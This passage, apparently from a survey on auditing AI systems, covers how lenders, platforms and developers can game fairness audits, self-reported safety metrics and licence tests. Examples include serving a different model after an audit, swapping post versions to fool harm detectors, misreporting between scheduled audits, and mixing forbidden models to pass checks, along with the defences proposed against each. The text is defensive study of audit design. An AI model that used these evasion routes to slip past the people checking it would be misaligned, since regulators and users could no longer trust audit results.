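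All of this depends on the declared class being narrow. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, considered a class that can fit any labelling, meaning that for every possible list of approvals and rejections it contains a model that produces exactly that list. They proved that the gap can then vary, over all the models in the version space, by

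2 − (share of men queried + share of women queried).

The gap can be anything from −1 to 1, so the largest possible variation is 2. The formula includes the number of questions in each group but not which people the auditor asked about, so no strategy can beat random sampling with the same number of questions in each group. This is because an answer about one applicant gives the auditor no information about any other.

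Take an audit of 250 men and 250 women out of the 10,000. It covers 5 percent of each group, so the variation is still 1.90, or 95 percent of the maximum. Suppose the lender approves 150 people in each sample, which is a perfect result. It can then switch to a model that repeats those 500 answers, approves the other 4,750 men and rejects the other 4,750 women. Its approval rates become

- men: (150 + 4,750) / 5,000 = 0.98
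- women: 150 / 5,000 = 0.03

The gap is now 0.95, and the auditor would get the same answers if it repeated its questions. The auditor would have to query 95 percent of each group to guarantee that the variation is at most 0.10.

No lender would want that model, because it ignores whether people can repay. The figure of 0.95 is the maximum that the recorded answers allow, not a forecast. A new random sample would expose such a change, as long as the lender didn't recognise the questions or know when they were coming. But the theorem shows that old answers alone can't keep a certificate valid.

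Real models are less flexible than the theorem assumes. When Godinot and colleagues simulated audits covering a tenth of three datasets, linear models left little room for manipulation on the two larger ones. Flexible models based on decision trees left much more, close to the maximum on two of the three datasets. On the smallest dataset, with 395 students, even simple models could fit many different labellings. An auditor who doesn't know which class of model the lender uses, or doesn't trust the lender's declaration of it, has to assume the most room for manipulation.

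Choosing questions carefully can still help if the auditor worries about discrimination in one direction only. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, derived a lower bound on how far the gap can rise after an audit of B people:

(N − B) / s_max,

where s_max is the size of the larger group and N is the number of people whose decisions the lender could reverse to widen the gap. In the example, these are the 2,000 rejected men and the 2,250 approved women, so N is 4,250. Even if the auditor somehow spent all 500 questions on these people, the gap could still rise by 3,750 / 5,000 = 0.75, from 0.15 to 0.90. A random audit would cover only about 212 of them and leave room for a rise of 0.81.

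Asking many more questions creates a different problem, because an auditor with enough answers can rebuild the model, which may be the lender's most valuable secret. In Ajarra and Basu's method, the auditor avoids this by learning how decisions compare across groups instead of learning the model. In their experiments, the auditor estimated the gap accurately while several models still fit the answers it had seen. They also designed a version for owners who corrupt some answers. It requires the chance of corruption to stay below one half for each comparison, whatever happened earlier in the audit. A lender that always lies about the same 25 women would violate this condition.

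### Checking answers against private data

An auditor who suspects doctored answers can compare them with those a believable model would produce. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) defines the auditor's prior as the set of models the auditor would find believable. The auditor passes a lender whose answers are fair and fit a model in that set.

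If the lender knows the prior, it can always pass. The proof is short:

1. The lender knows which models count as fair, because the rule is public.
2. By assumption, it also knows which models the auditor would believe.
3. At least one model is both fair and believable, since otherwise the auditor could fail every lender without running an audit.
4. The lender finds such a model and answers the audit with it, while its customers continue to get the old one.

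An auditor that judges answers against a public dataset is easy to fool. To prevent this, the auditor can build a private dataset of cases for which it knows the right answer, keep the answers secret and flag any lender whose replies differ from them too much. A lender that doesn't know the answers can only change as few of its replies as possible and hope that the total difference stays under the limit.

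Garcia Bourrée and colleagues calculated the chance of catching this lender by treating each list of n replies as a point in n-dimensional space. The believable lists form a ball of radius τ around the auditor's answers, and the fair lists form a flat surface at a distance δ from the ball's centre. Cheating moves the lender from its honest point to the nearest point on the surface, and the auditor catches it if it lands outside the ball. If the honest point is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball, the chance of detection is

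1 − (1 / W_n) × [ ∫ sinⁿθ dθ + (δ/τ)(1 − δ²/τ²)^((n−1)/2) ],

where the integral runs from 0 to arccos(δ/τ) and W_n is the same integral taken from 0 to π/2. (The published formula subtracts the last term instead of adding it, which can produce probabilities above 1.) With 1,000 questions, the chance is about 6 percent if δ is 2 percent of τ, 52 percent if it is 5 percent and 98 percent if it is 10 percent. If the auditor's own answers satisfy parity perfectly, δ is zero and so is the chance of detection.

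The guarantee assumes that every honest lender's model is inside the ball, so the auditor never falsely accuses an honest lender. The assumption that all points in the ball are equally likely is harder to accept. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, and fewer than one point in 20,000 is deeper than 1 percent of the radius. The calculation therefore describes lenders whose honest models only just pass, so almost any change to a model moves it outside the ball.

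A lender can cheat if its model is more accurate than the auditor requires. Suppose the auditor asks 1,000 questions, half about men and half about women, and tolerates errors on 15 percent of them. If the honest model gets 10 percent wrong, the lender can falsify 50 replies. Each one can shrink the gap in approval rates between men and women by 1/500, so the lender can hide a gap of 0.10. Asking 10,000 questions wouldn't help, because the lender could then falsify 500 replies and hide the same gap.

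The experiments by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues fit this account. Their models used US census data to predict who has a job, and photographs of celebrities to predict features such as smiling. To simulate cheating, the researchers applied four standard methods for making models fairer only to the answers that the auditor would see. This hid gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, in most cases nearly the whole original gap. The researchers then set the error limit from the best accuracy they could achieve and increased the audit from 100 questions to 5,000. The unfairness a cheat could hide undetected fell to zero for smiling, an easy task on which the models had similar accuracy. In the other cases, some unfairness stayed hidden however many questions the auditor asked.

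### Hiding the questions

The auditor can also keep the lender from knowing which answers it checks. In the protocol Godinot and colleagues proposed in 2026, the two sides agree on a large set of candidate cases, and the lender commits to a decision on every one. The auditor then looks up a random selection using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method of fetching records from a database without revealing to its owner which ones. Each lookup takes about an eighth of a second in a one-gigabyte database.

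To catch false answers, the auditor includes a few check questions to which it already knows the model's real answer, perhaps because it asked earlier as an ordinary customer. If the lender falsifies m of n answers, and each of k check questions has a probability q of going unrecognised, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k.

The table gives the results Godinot and colleagues calculated for a developer trying to hide half of its gap, with 50 check questions and q = 0.8.

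| Data and groups | Falsified answers, ordinary audit | Falsified answers, hidden questions | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The share of false answers doubles because the developer can't predict which cases the auditor will draw. It needs a margin for bad luck, so in these examples it removes the whole gap instead of half. Detection depends on this share, which would stay the same if only the number of cases doubled. Hiding the questions does little for the hate speech data, where the gap is tiny and one group makes up only 8 percent of the cases.

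The developer still knows the candidate set and can falsify its answers for the whole set. Only the check questions connect the audit to the decisions that customers receive, so the auditor must still obtain some of those decisions secretly.

### Proofs about a secret model

Cryptographers have tried to make that connection directly. The developer first computes a short string, called a commitment, from its model and hands it over. The string reveals nothing about the model, but the developer cannot later produce a different model that matches it. The developer then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces an auditor that a statement about the committed model is true without revealing anything else about the model. This would keep the model secret and address the risk that the developer switches models after the audit.

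*FairProof* (2024) describes a system that gives each customer a certificate of how fair the model is at that customer's data point, along with a proof that every customer gets the same model. Without such a proof, a company could mix several models behind one service, which also defeats some licensing rules. The system is slow and handles only fully connected networks, a simple type of neural network.

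*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) speeds up the process by moving most of the work to a later audit. The developer commits to a model and proves that it meets the parity rule on a dataset the developer chooses. When a customer sends a query, both sides sign a record of what they sent, and the customer gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the query and the answer. Later, the developer proves that the gap over all recorded queries is within the limit and that a random selection of answers came from the committed model.

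A developer that commits to a fair model and serves a different one is very likely to fail this audit. With a million recorded answers, the design calls for checking about 7,600. If only one answer in 1,000 came from another model, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^7,600, or more than 99.9 percent. To hide its gap, the lender in the example would need to change about 5 percent of its answers. An honest developer has no mismatches to find, so mismatches are a suitable basis for a heavy fine.

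In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) calculate an upper bound on the parity gap from the model's weights and some summary statistics about the population, such as how much average income differs between groups. They then prove that they did the calculation correctly, without running the model inside the proof.

| System | Largest network reported | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *FairProof* | 130 parameters | about 4 minutes per query while the customer waits |
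| OATH, by Franzese and colleagues | 42.5 million parameters | 0.23 seconds per query while the customer waits, 9.7 seconds per query in the audit |
| FairZK, by Zhang and colleagues | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds for one proof |

These networks are tiny next to a modern language model. Zhang and colleagues cite zkLLM, a system that can prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model in 15 minutes. Proving 7,600 runs one after another at that speed would take 79 days.

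FairZK trades precision for speed, and its bounds are too loose to limit the gap. In tests on income data, a network with a true gap of 0.095 had a proved bound of 56.99, which rules out nothing because no gap can exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the bound as a score for comparing models of the same design, but the score is crude. Another network's gap was 0.007, less than a tenth as large, but its score was only 4 percent lower, at 54.79.

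OATH measures the real gap, but only over the queries on record, and its guarantee holds only if nobody invents customers. If the lender submitted applications from 2,000 fictitious women with excellent finances, and the model approved them all, the approval rate for women would rise from 45 percent to 61 percent. The proof would still be valid, because the committed model would have produced every answer. Franzese and colleagues rely on outside mechanisms to authenticate customers and penalise false information, and they assume that the developer, the auditor and the customers don't collude. The proof also wouldn't show whether the lender's staff overruled the model's answers.

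A regulator also has to choose the right fairness test. The lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving women at random until their approval rate matched men's. A stricter test, equal opportunity, compares approval rates only among people who would repay. OATH can handle this test too, but someone has to supply the repayment records, which usually belong to the lender.

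## Safety metrics that platforms report about themselves

Fairness auditors can choose their own questions, but many regulators rely on figures that companies compile about themselves. Three recent European laws require companies to report such figures repeatedly, and auditors check only some of the figures. Most of these companies are online platforms, which use AI systems to recommend posts and remove those that break the rules. A platform can partly choose what it counts and how many cases it examines, and it may know when the auditor will check.

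### What the laws require

The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes the most detailed duties. When a platform removes or restricts a post, it must send the decision and its reasons to a public database "without undue delay". Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must publish a transparency report at least every six months, according to the European Commission, while smaller services publish one a year. The reports include how many posts the platform removed and how accurate its automated moderation was. At least once a year, the largest platforms must also assess the risks their services create and undergo an independent audit.

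The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* requires the regulator Ofcom to send each covered service a notice once a year, and the service must then produce a transparency report. Ofcom decides what each report must contain. The register of covered services is dated 10 July 2026 (Littlewood and Miah, 2026, *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services*). The first reports are due by summer 2027, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

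Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to document and analyse how their systems behave for as long as they are in use, but it sets no reporting dates. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists the monitoring duty as already in force for AI in some regulated products. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, so for now companies can largely choose their own measures.

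### Scores that fall while harm does not

Ofcom has recommended that platforms collect safety metrics when they test their recommender systems, and has warned that users may game the rankings. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) considered platforms that game the safety metrics, and asked when a good score still guarantees that users see little harmful content.

In this model, a detector scores each post from 0 (looks harmless) to 1 (looks harmful). The platform's score is the average over everything it recommends, and the platform passes if that average stays within a budget, such as 0.20. But a detector may give different scores to two versions of a post that differ only in thumbnail, caption or wording. A platform can then lower its score by showing whichever version scores lowest, while still recommending the same harmful material.

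In the main example, one harmful post scores 0.85 in its original version and 0.10 in an altered one. A platform that recommended only this post could lower its own score by the same amount by switching to the altered version. It would then pass easily, although every recommendation would still be harmful.

To prevent this, the auditor groups versions with the same meaning into classes, publishes the classes in advance and scores every version at the highest score in its class. Switching versions then changes nothing. Write M for the platform's average under the new scores, H for the share of its recommendations that are harmful, and α for the lowest score that any harmful class receives. Each harmful recommendation scores at least α, so M is at least α × H, and therefore

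H ≤ M / α.

The three harmful classes in the example score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, so α, the lowest of these scores, is 0.85. If a platform stays within the budget of 0.20, the harmful share of its recommendations is at most 0.20 / 0.85 ≈ 0.235. Under the original scores, the lowest-scoring harmful version gets 0.10, so the bound is 0.20 / 0.10 = 2. A share can't exceed 1, so this bound doesn't limit harmful recommendations at all.

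Scoring each version at its class average would also remove the gain from switching, but the guarantee would be weaker. Burnat and Davidson proved that taking the class maximum is the mildest rule that treats all versions in a class alike and never lowers a score the detector gave. They also calculated what a platform would recommend if it maximised engagement within the budget of 0.20, first in the main example and then in 500 randomly generated ones.

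| Scoring rule | Most harm the budget allows | Harm in the main example | Average harm in 500 random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version separately | no limit | 100% | 100% |
| Class average | 42.1% | 14.6% | 26.6% |
| Class maximum | 23.5% | 7.4% | 11.6% |

The maximum rule reduced the platform's engagement by 18 percent in the main example, so platforms would have a reason to resist it. It could also penalize harmless content, because if the detector wrongly gives one version a high score, the score of its whole class rises.

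A more basic difficulty is that the auditor has to know which classes are harmful to calculate α, and an auditor who knew that for every class could just count the harmful recommendations. The bound is more useful if the auditor labels a sample of classes and assumes that the detector does as well on the rest. But that assumption can fail badly. If the detector gives every version of one harmful post a score of 0.05 or less, the bound becomes 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 and is again useless. Burnat and Davidson advise auditors to report such classes separately and leave them out of the guarantee.

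Labelling errors are dangerous for a similar reason. People who check the classes may agree on almost every version, but if they mistake one harmful version for a harmless one, the platform can recommend that version to everyone. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to the worst case. The guarantee also doesn't cover versions missing from the published classes, and it holds only if the platform keeps an accurate record of what it recommended.

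### Misreports between audits and behind small samples

A sound metric still leaves the platform free to report it falsely. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated twelve reports at six-month intervals. In each round the platform reports a rate, with a higher rate looking better, and the number of cases behind it. An auditor who checks that round learns the true rate and flags the report if the difference is larger than the 95 percent margin of error,

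1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the reported rate and n is the number of cases.

Suppose a platform reports that it removed 40 percent of illegal posts within a day, when the true figure is 35 percent. If an auditor checks 1,000 cases, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.24 / 1,000), or about 3 percentage points, and the auditor flags the five-point difference. With 100 cases, the margin is about 10 points, and the auditor does not flag it. The auditor would need at least 369 cases to do so.

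Burnat and Davidson use this arithmetic to prove a simple lemma about auditors who fix their dates in advance and apply only this test. If the auditor skips any round, the platform can misreport in that round. Even if the auditor checks every round, the platform can report on fewer cases, and any misreport between the two margins (here, 3 to 10 points) will pass.

The paper then tests several audit policies against a platform that exaggerates by five points. The escalating policy in the table starts with two scheduled audits and checks every later round once an audit finds a difference of more than four points.

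| Audit policy | Exaggerates in every round | Exaggerates when it expects no audit | Exaggerates with 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every third round, announced | caught | missed | missed |
| Every third round, with a minimum of 500 cases | caught | missed | caught |
| Escalating | caught | missed | missed |
| Four random rounds, announced | caught | missed | missed |
| Four random rounds, kept secret | caught | caught | not tested |

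The minimum sample size works because the auditor flags any report with fewer than 500 cases, whatever the reported rate. This rule would also flag an honest platform with few users in some country, so the auditor needs a way to tell whether a platform had few cases to report or left some out.

Escalation reduced the number of unaudited rounds from ten to four when the platform exaggerated every time. It never started when the platform was honest on the scheduled dates. When samples were small, escalation started because the auditor noticed the five-point difference, but the auditor then applied the same wide margin in all eight audits and accepted the figure each time. The auditor could have combined the eight samples of 100 cases. At a rate of 0.4, their joint margin is about 0.034, narrow enough to detect a five-point exaggeration repeated in every round.

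Randomly chosen dates helped only if the platform didn't know them. When it had to guess, the auditor caught it in all 30 simulated runs. A platform that guesses four dates out of twelve escapes only if it gets all four right, a 1 in 495 chance. If the platform has to keep the underlying records, a real auditor could draw the dates after the reports are in, so that there is no schedule to leak.

With four audits, repeated checking gave an honest platform a 17 to 20 percent chance of at least one false alarm over the six simulated years. Widening the margin to account for the number of audits cut this to below 7 percent, but the auditor then took 1.5 rounds (nine months) longer to catch a platform that calculates its figure in five defensible ways and reports the highest.

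The benchmark makes the auditor's job easier than in practice, because its audits always reveal the exact truth. It also leaves out fines, costs and reputations, so it can't show which of these tricks would be worth using.

### Blind spots from privacy protection

Auditors often need data about individual users, and a regulator may want to protect those users' privacy even from the auditor. Differential privacy does this by adding random noise to each statistic, so the result hardly depends on whether any one person's record is in the data. Stronger protection requires more noise, which makes the statistics less accurate. An auditor with a fixed "privacy budget" can make one statistic more accurate only by making another less accurate.

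Burnat and Davidson's *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models a developer that knows how the auditor has divided its privacy budget and its investigators' time. The noise is random, but the developer knows in advance which statistics will have the most of it. It chooses its safety work to minimise the cost of that work plus the harm visible to the auditor. It therefore neglects whatever the auditor sees poorly, as agents neglect any task that nobody measures.

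In a worked example, three harms are equal in size, but the first matters three times as much to society as each of the others. If the auditor divides its investigators' time and privacy budget evenly, the developer leaves about 84 percent of each harm in place. If the auditor puts 60 percent of the time and 80 percent of the privacy budget into the first harm, the developer leaves 69 percent of that harm and 95 percent of the other two.

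The remaining harm falls by 5 percent, from 4.19 to 3.97, when weighted by importance, but rises by 3 percent, from 2.51 to 2.59, when counted equally. Burnat and Davidson report a larger improvement of 17 percent on their own measure, but that measure gives less weight to harm the auditor can observe, so some of the improvement comes from better observation rather than less harm.

They proved that a strategic developer makes matters worse only in a special case, where two statistics are alike except in how well the auditor can see them, and the harder one to see counts at least as much in their measure. In other cases the developer's response can help, for example if the auditor looks hardest at what matters most. In simulations with harms of unequal importance, an auditor that anticipated the response scored 13 to 20 percent better on their measure than one that divided its resources by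 importance.

The model assumes that the regulator or a trusted service adds the noise. If the developer added the noise and nobody could check how much, the developer could use it to hide anything it wanted and claim that the noise was there to protect privacy.

### What audits of the EU database found

All three studies are synthetic. Burnat and Davidson invented the platforms and set many of the numbers so that the trick being studied would work. Their results show how a company could game its reports, but not whether any company does, or how often.

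Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, examined all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted to the EU's public database in its first 100 days. They found many inconsistencies, both within the records and with the platforms' own transparency reports, and X had the most.

The Commission then introduced a common template for the reports and matched its categories to those in the database. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents large-scale consistency checks as one of the template's benefits. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci carried out such a check in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026), using the first reports to follow the template, which cover the second half of 2025. They still found substantial inconsistencies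 for all eight platforms. The table shows how often some of these platforms acted on their own initiative against content that broke their terms, a count that should be the same in the reports and the database.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in its own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
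| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | none | 20.87 million |

YouTube's report has about 176 times as many actions as the database. Snapchat's difference goes the other way for actions that began with a notice of illegal content, with 1.76 million in the database and 2,961 in its report. Platforms leaving actions out of the database therefore can't explain every difference.

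Some patterns resemble the tricks in the simulations. X sent almost nothing to the database for the first 56 days of the period, and half of its records arrived more than a month after the decision. X also reported making nearly all its decisions without automation and on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. But they could not establish the causes of these patterns. Separate teams may compile the two sets of figures or interpret the same instruction differently. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026), which compares the database's categories with platforms' terms, suggests that poor design may explain part of the heavy use of catch-all categories.

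The choice of metric also affects how well a system appears to perform in these reports. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' content had an accuracy of 98.9 percent but a recall of 0.15 percent. Recall is normally the share of rule-breaking posts that a system catches. Both figures can be true because most posts are harmless. If 1 percent of posts break the rules, a system that never removes anything is 99 percent accurate. For advertisements, YouTube reported a recall of 99.96 percent. The two recall figures are so far apart that they may not measure the same thing.

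Fining every mismatch would make little sense at present, because all eight platforms would have to pay and the auditor would not learn which had cheated. Clearer definitions would help, and so would automatic checks that reject badly formatted reports before publication, as Trujillo and colleagues recommend. Once honest platforms can reliably pass the audit, a large mismatch will be better evidence of cheating.

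Even if the two records agreed perfectly, the same action could be missing from both, because the platform writes both. Checks against outside figures are harder to evade. For example, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, and anyone can see from the country's population of 18 million that something is wrong. To check moderation decisions, an auditor could ask users for the explanations they received and look for the matching records in the public database. This would be slow, because the database contains no personal data and no direct links to the posts.

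## Licences and prizes tied to test results

A regulator can charge developers to enter the market and let test results decide how much they may earn there, so that a developer with a bad model expects to lose money by applying. If the regulator relied on companies' reports instead, it would have to find the false ones. Singh and colleagues design licences that only compliant developers would want to buy. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, add prizes for doing better than the law requires.

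### A fee and a menu of licences

The idea comes from drug regulation. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) consider a company that knows whether its drug works and a regulator that doesn't. They point out that the regulator's statistical standard affects how a self-interested company behaves. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, that chance is worth $5 million, so the company won't test a drug it knows is useless. If approval is worth $1 billion, the chance is worth $50 million, so the company expects to profit from testing even useless drugs.

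In the version for AI, a developer pays an entry fee C and picks a licence from a menu. A licence is a rule that turns test results into a payout, for example by setting the highest price the developer may charge. No payout can exceed a cap, R. Each model has a result distribution, which gives the probability of every possible test result, and the regulator's rule classes each distribution as compliant or forbidden. The menu has to meet two conditions:

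- Obedience: a developer with a forbidden distribution cannot expect a payout above C from any licence.
- Feasibility: a developer with a compliant distribution can expect a payout above C from at least one licence.

If both hold, compliant developers enter and the others stay away, although the regulator never learns directly which is which.

Suppose the rule requires accuracy above 80 percent, the fee is $15 million and the test is a single question. The licence pays $18.75 million for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A developer with 80 percent accuracy expects to receive 0.8 × $18.75 million, which equals the fee, and one with 90 percent accuracy expects about $16.9 million. A developer therefore expects to profit only if its accuracy is above 80 percent. A real licence would need a better test, but the arithmetic would be the same.

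Singh and colleagues proved that a menu meeting both conditions exists if and only if the set of forbidden distributions is closed and convex. A closed set includes its own boundary. For example, the set is closed if the rule forbids accuracy of 80 percent or less, but not if it forbids only accuracy below 80 percent. The boundary must be included because expected payouts change smoothly with accuracy, so if developers just below 80 percent cannot profit, a developer at exactly 80 percent cannot either.

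Convex means that every mixture of forbidden distributions is also forbidden. Suppose a licence pays an average of $12 million for one forbidden model and $14 million for another. A developer that sends each test case to one of the two at random, with equal probability, will average $13 million. Under every licence on the menu, a mixture's average payment lies between those for its two models, so if neither model's payment covers the $15 million fee, no mixture's does. A rule that classes a mixture of forbidden models as compliant therefore breaks one of the two conditions.

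Conversely, if the forbidden set is closed and convex, a flat boundary separates it from any compliant distribution. That boundary gives a way to score test results so that the compliant developer has a higher average score than any forbidden one. The regulator then rescales the scores so that the best forbidden developer earns exactly C and every payout falls between 0 and R. The compliant developer earns more than C, so a menu with one such licence for each compliant distribution meets both conditions.

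### Mixing forbidden models

A developer could easily mix models in practice. AI services already route requests among several models, and Velasevic and colleagues point out that customers usually cannot see how they do it. Singh and colleagues show the danger with a test that has three possible results and a regulator that forbids three distributions.

| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
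| Forbidden model 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Forbidden model 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Forbidden model 3 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Equal mixture | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The naive regulator tests the developer against each forbidden model separately. It calculates the probability of the observed results under the developer's declared distribution, which is the equal mixture, and divides it by their probability under the forbidden model that fits them best. The licence pays more when this ratio is larger.

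No single result favours the mixture over all the forbidden models, because each result has a probability of 1/3 under the mixture and 0.35 under two of the forbidden models, a ratio of 0.95. But over a whole sample, the regulator has to compare the mixture with one forbidden model at a time, and each forbidden model gives one of the results a probability of only 0.30. Three test cases that give one of each result have a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.03704 under the mixture and 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.03675 under any forbidden model, a ratio of 1.0078.

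If the three results occur equally often, the ratio grows by this factor with every three cases, reaching about 2.2 after 300 cases, 49 after 1,500 and 2,400 after 3,000. Real samples are uneven, which slows the growth, but in the long run the ratio still grows without limit. Collecting more evidence therefore makes the regulator more confident in a developer that has only forbidden models.

A regulator can avoid this by testing against every mixture of the three forbidden distributions. The developer's own distribution is then on the forbidden list, so the best-fitting forbidden distribution always fits at least as well as the declared one, and the ratio never exceeds 1. In simulations by Singh and colleagues, the mixture got a profitable licence from the naive regulator but not from this one.

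### Checklists, worst groups and averages

Suppose a rule requires a model to answer more than 75 percent of questions correctly in both English and Spanish. One model scores 90 percent in English and 65 percent in Spanish, and another scores the reverse. The rule forbids both, but a service that picks between them at random scores 77.5 percent in each language and complies. The forbidden set is therefore not convex.

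The same problem affects most checklists on which failing any item means failing overall. The forbidden set is then the union of the sets that fail each item, and a union of convex sets is rarely convex. Standards for the worst-served group work like checklists with one item per group. So does a limit on the gap in approval rates that applies in both directions, because a lender could mix a model that favours men with one that favours women and stay within the limit.

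A threshold on an average satisfies the condition, because the average of a mixture always lies between the averages of its parts. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest replacing a worst-group standard with a weighted average across groups. This gives up much of the original standard's purpose, since a model that scores 98 percent in English and 64 percent in Spanish averages 81 percent and would pass a threshold of 80 percent. Alternatively, they suggest also forbidding all mixtures of forbidden models, but this would exclude an honest developer whose single model scores 77.5 percent in both languages.

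The obstacle is smaller if the regulator has many test cases. The proof relies on a mixture's expected payout being the average of its parts' expected payouts. That is true when the payout depends on one case, but with many independent cases the payout can depend on the whole pattern of results. The regulator can set separate English and Spanish tests and pay only if the developer passes both. If a developer below the Spanish standard has at most a 6 percent chance of passing the Spanish test, it has at most a 6 percent chance of passing both, however good its English. A developer comfortably above both standards, with a 90 percent chance of passing each test, has at least an 80 percent chance of passing both.

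The random mixture would also pass, but its users would actually get right answers 77.5 percent of the time in each language. Random switching may be acceptable for quiz questions but not for medical advice, where wrong answers do more harm and the regulator may want a limit on each model separately. Developers who barely meet several standards lose out, because they could fail any of the tests by bad luck. Regulators can keep their checklists if they use large samples and accept that some borderline developers will stay out.

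### Licences as tests and as bets

The simplest licence pays R after a pass and nothing after a failure. A non-compliant developer that pays a fee C to take the test can expect to receive R times its chance of passing, so deterring it from applying requires that chance to be at most C/R. With a fee of $15 million and a payment capped at $250 million, the limit is 6 percent. In statistics, this chance of passing is the false positive rate of a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the developer is non-compliant, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

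A test can also be too strict. In a small simulation of whether a model used a sensitive attribute, Singh and colleagues set the ratio of the fee to the reward for passing (C/R) at 0.15. Under the strictest tests, even compliant developers passed less than 15 percent of the time, so they had no reason to enter. The regulator must also charge the fee for every attempt. If one fee covered ten independent attempts at a test with a 6 percent false positive rate, a noncompliant developer would have a 46 percent chance of passing at least once.

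When test cases arrive one after another, the developer can instead bet on its own results. Its payout after n cases is

min { C × [1 + λ₁(h₁ − τ)] × … × [1 + λₙ(hₙ − τ)], R },

where hᵢ is the score on case i, τ is the average score the rule requires and λᵢ is a stake that the developer chooses before it sees the result. The sum starts at the fee and rises whenever a score beats the standard, much like the running score in the audit of token bills.

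Suppose the standard is 80 percent accuracy and the developer always chooses λ = 0.625. Each right answer multiplies the sum by 1.125, and each wrong answer halves it. For a developer with exactly 80 percent accuracy, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, so the developer gains nothing on average. With 90 right answers out of 100, the $15 million grows to about $590 million, and the developer receives the cap of $250 million. With 80 right answers, the $15 million shrinks to about $180,000. A developer only slightly above the standard would choose a smaller stake and need more cases.

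An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the developer is non-compliant. Bates and colleagues showed that every payout rule that deters non-compliant applicants is an e-value multiplied by the fee. They assumed a single set of results or a number of rounds fixed in advance. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this result to applicants who can stop testing whenever they like, perhaps after a lucky run. The e-value must then average at most 1 for a non-compliant developer under every stopping rule, a condition that the betting licence meets.

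They also consider a regulator that opens the market in stages and cannot take back access it has granted. The chance that a non-compliant developer's evidence ever reaches level a is at most 1/a, so access worth r granted at that level is worth at most r/a on average to such a developer. The regulator can choose any set of milestones for which these amounts add up to no more than the fee. For a fee of $15 million, it could grant access worth $50 million when the evidence reaches 10 and a further $200 million at 20, because 50/10 + 200/20 = 15. A developer could then start with a small market while the evidence for a larger one accumulates.

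### Birds and loan approvals

Singh and colleagues tested their licences on Waterbirds, a set of images in which photographed birds are pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training images, 95 percent of the waterbirds appear over water, so a model can do well by relying on the background. The regulator wanted to exclude models that did this.

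One developer trained its model in the ordinary way. A second used a method that focuses on the group of images where the model does worst, which makes the background less useful to the model. The regulator's forbidden set contained the ordinary model and every mixture of it with random guessing. With C = 15 and R = 250, the regulator first used 300 images to find the closest forbidden distribution, and the second developer's licence then grew to the cap. The first developer never recovered its fee. Almost all of the difference between the two came from images where the bird and the background didn't match.

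The test was favourable because the regulator defined the forbidden set using the same model it then had to reject. A real regulator would face models that rely on the background in ways it hadn't anticipated, and some of them could fall outside its set. The experiment shows that the payouts work when the regulator can describe non-compliance precisely.

In the fairness simulation, the regulator allowed a gap of up to 0.6 between two groups' approval rates, and developers bet that their gap was within that limit. The bet scored each pair of people, one from each group, as 1 if the two decisions differed and 0 if they matched. Developers with a gap of 0.6 could not profit, but neither could some compliant developers with smaller gaps. Those with a gap of 0.5 tended to stay out, and developers began to take part at about 0.45.

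The score causes this problem because two decisions often differ by chance. In the simulation, one group's approval rate was 10 percent, so even if the other group's rate were the same, 18 percent of pairs of decisions would differ. The problem gets much worse under realistic limits. A lender that approves 60 percent of both men and women has no gap, but 48 percent of its pairs differ, so it would lose its fee under a limit of 0.05.

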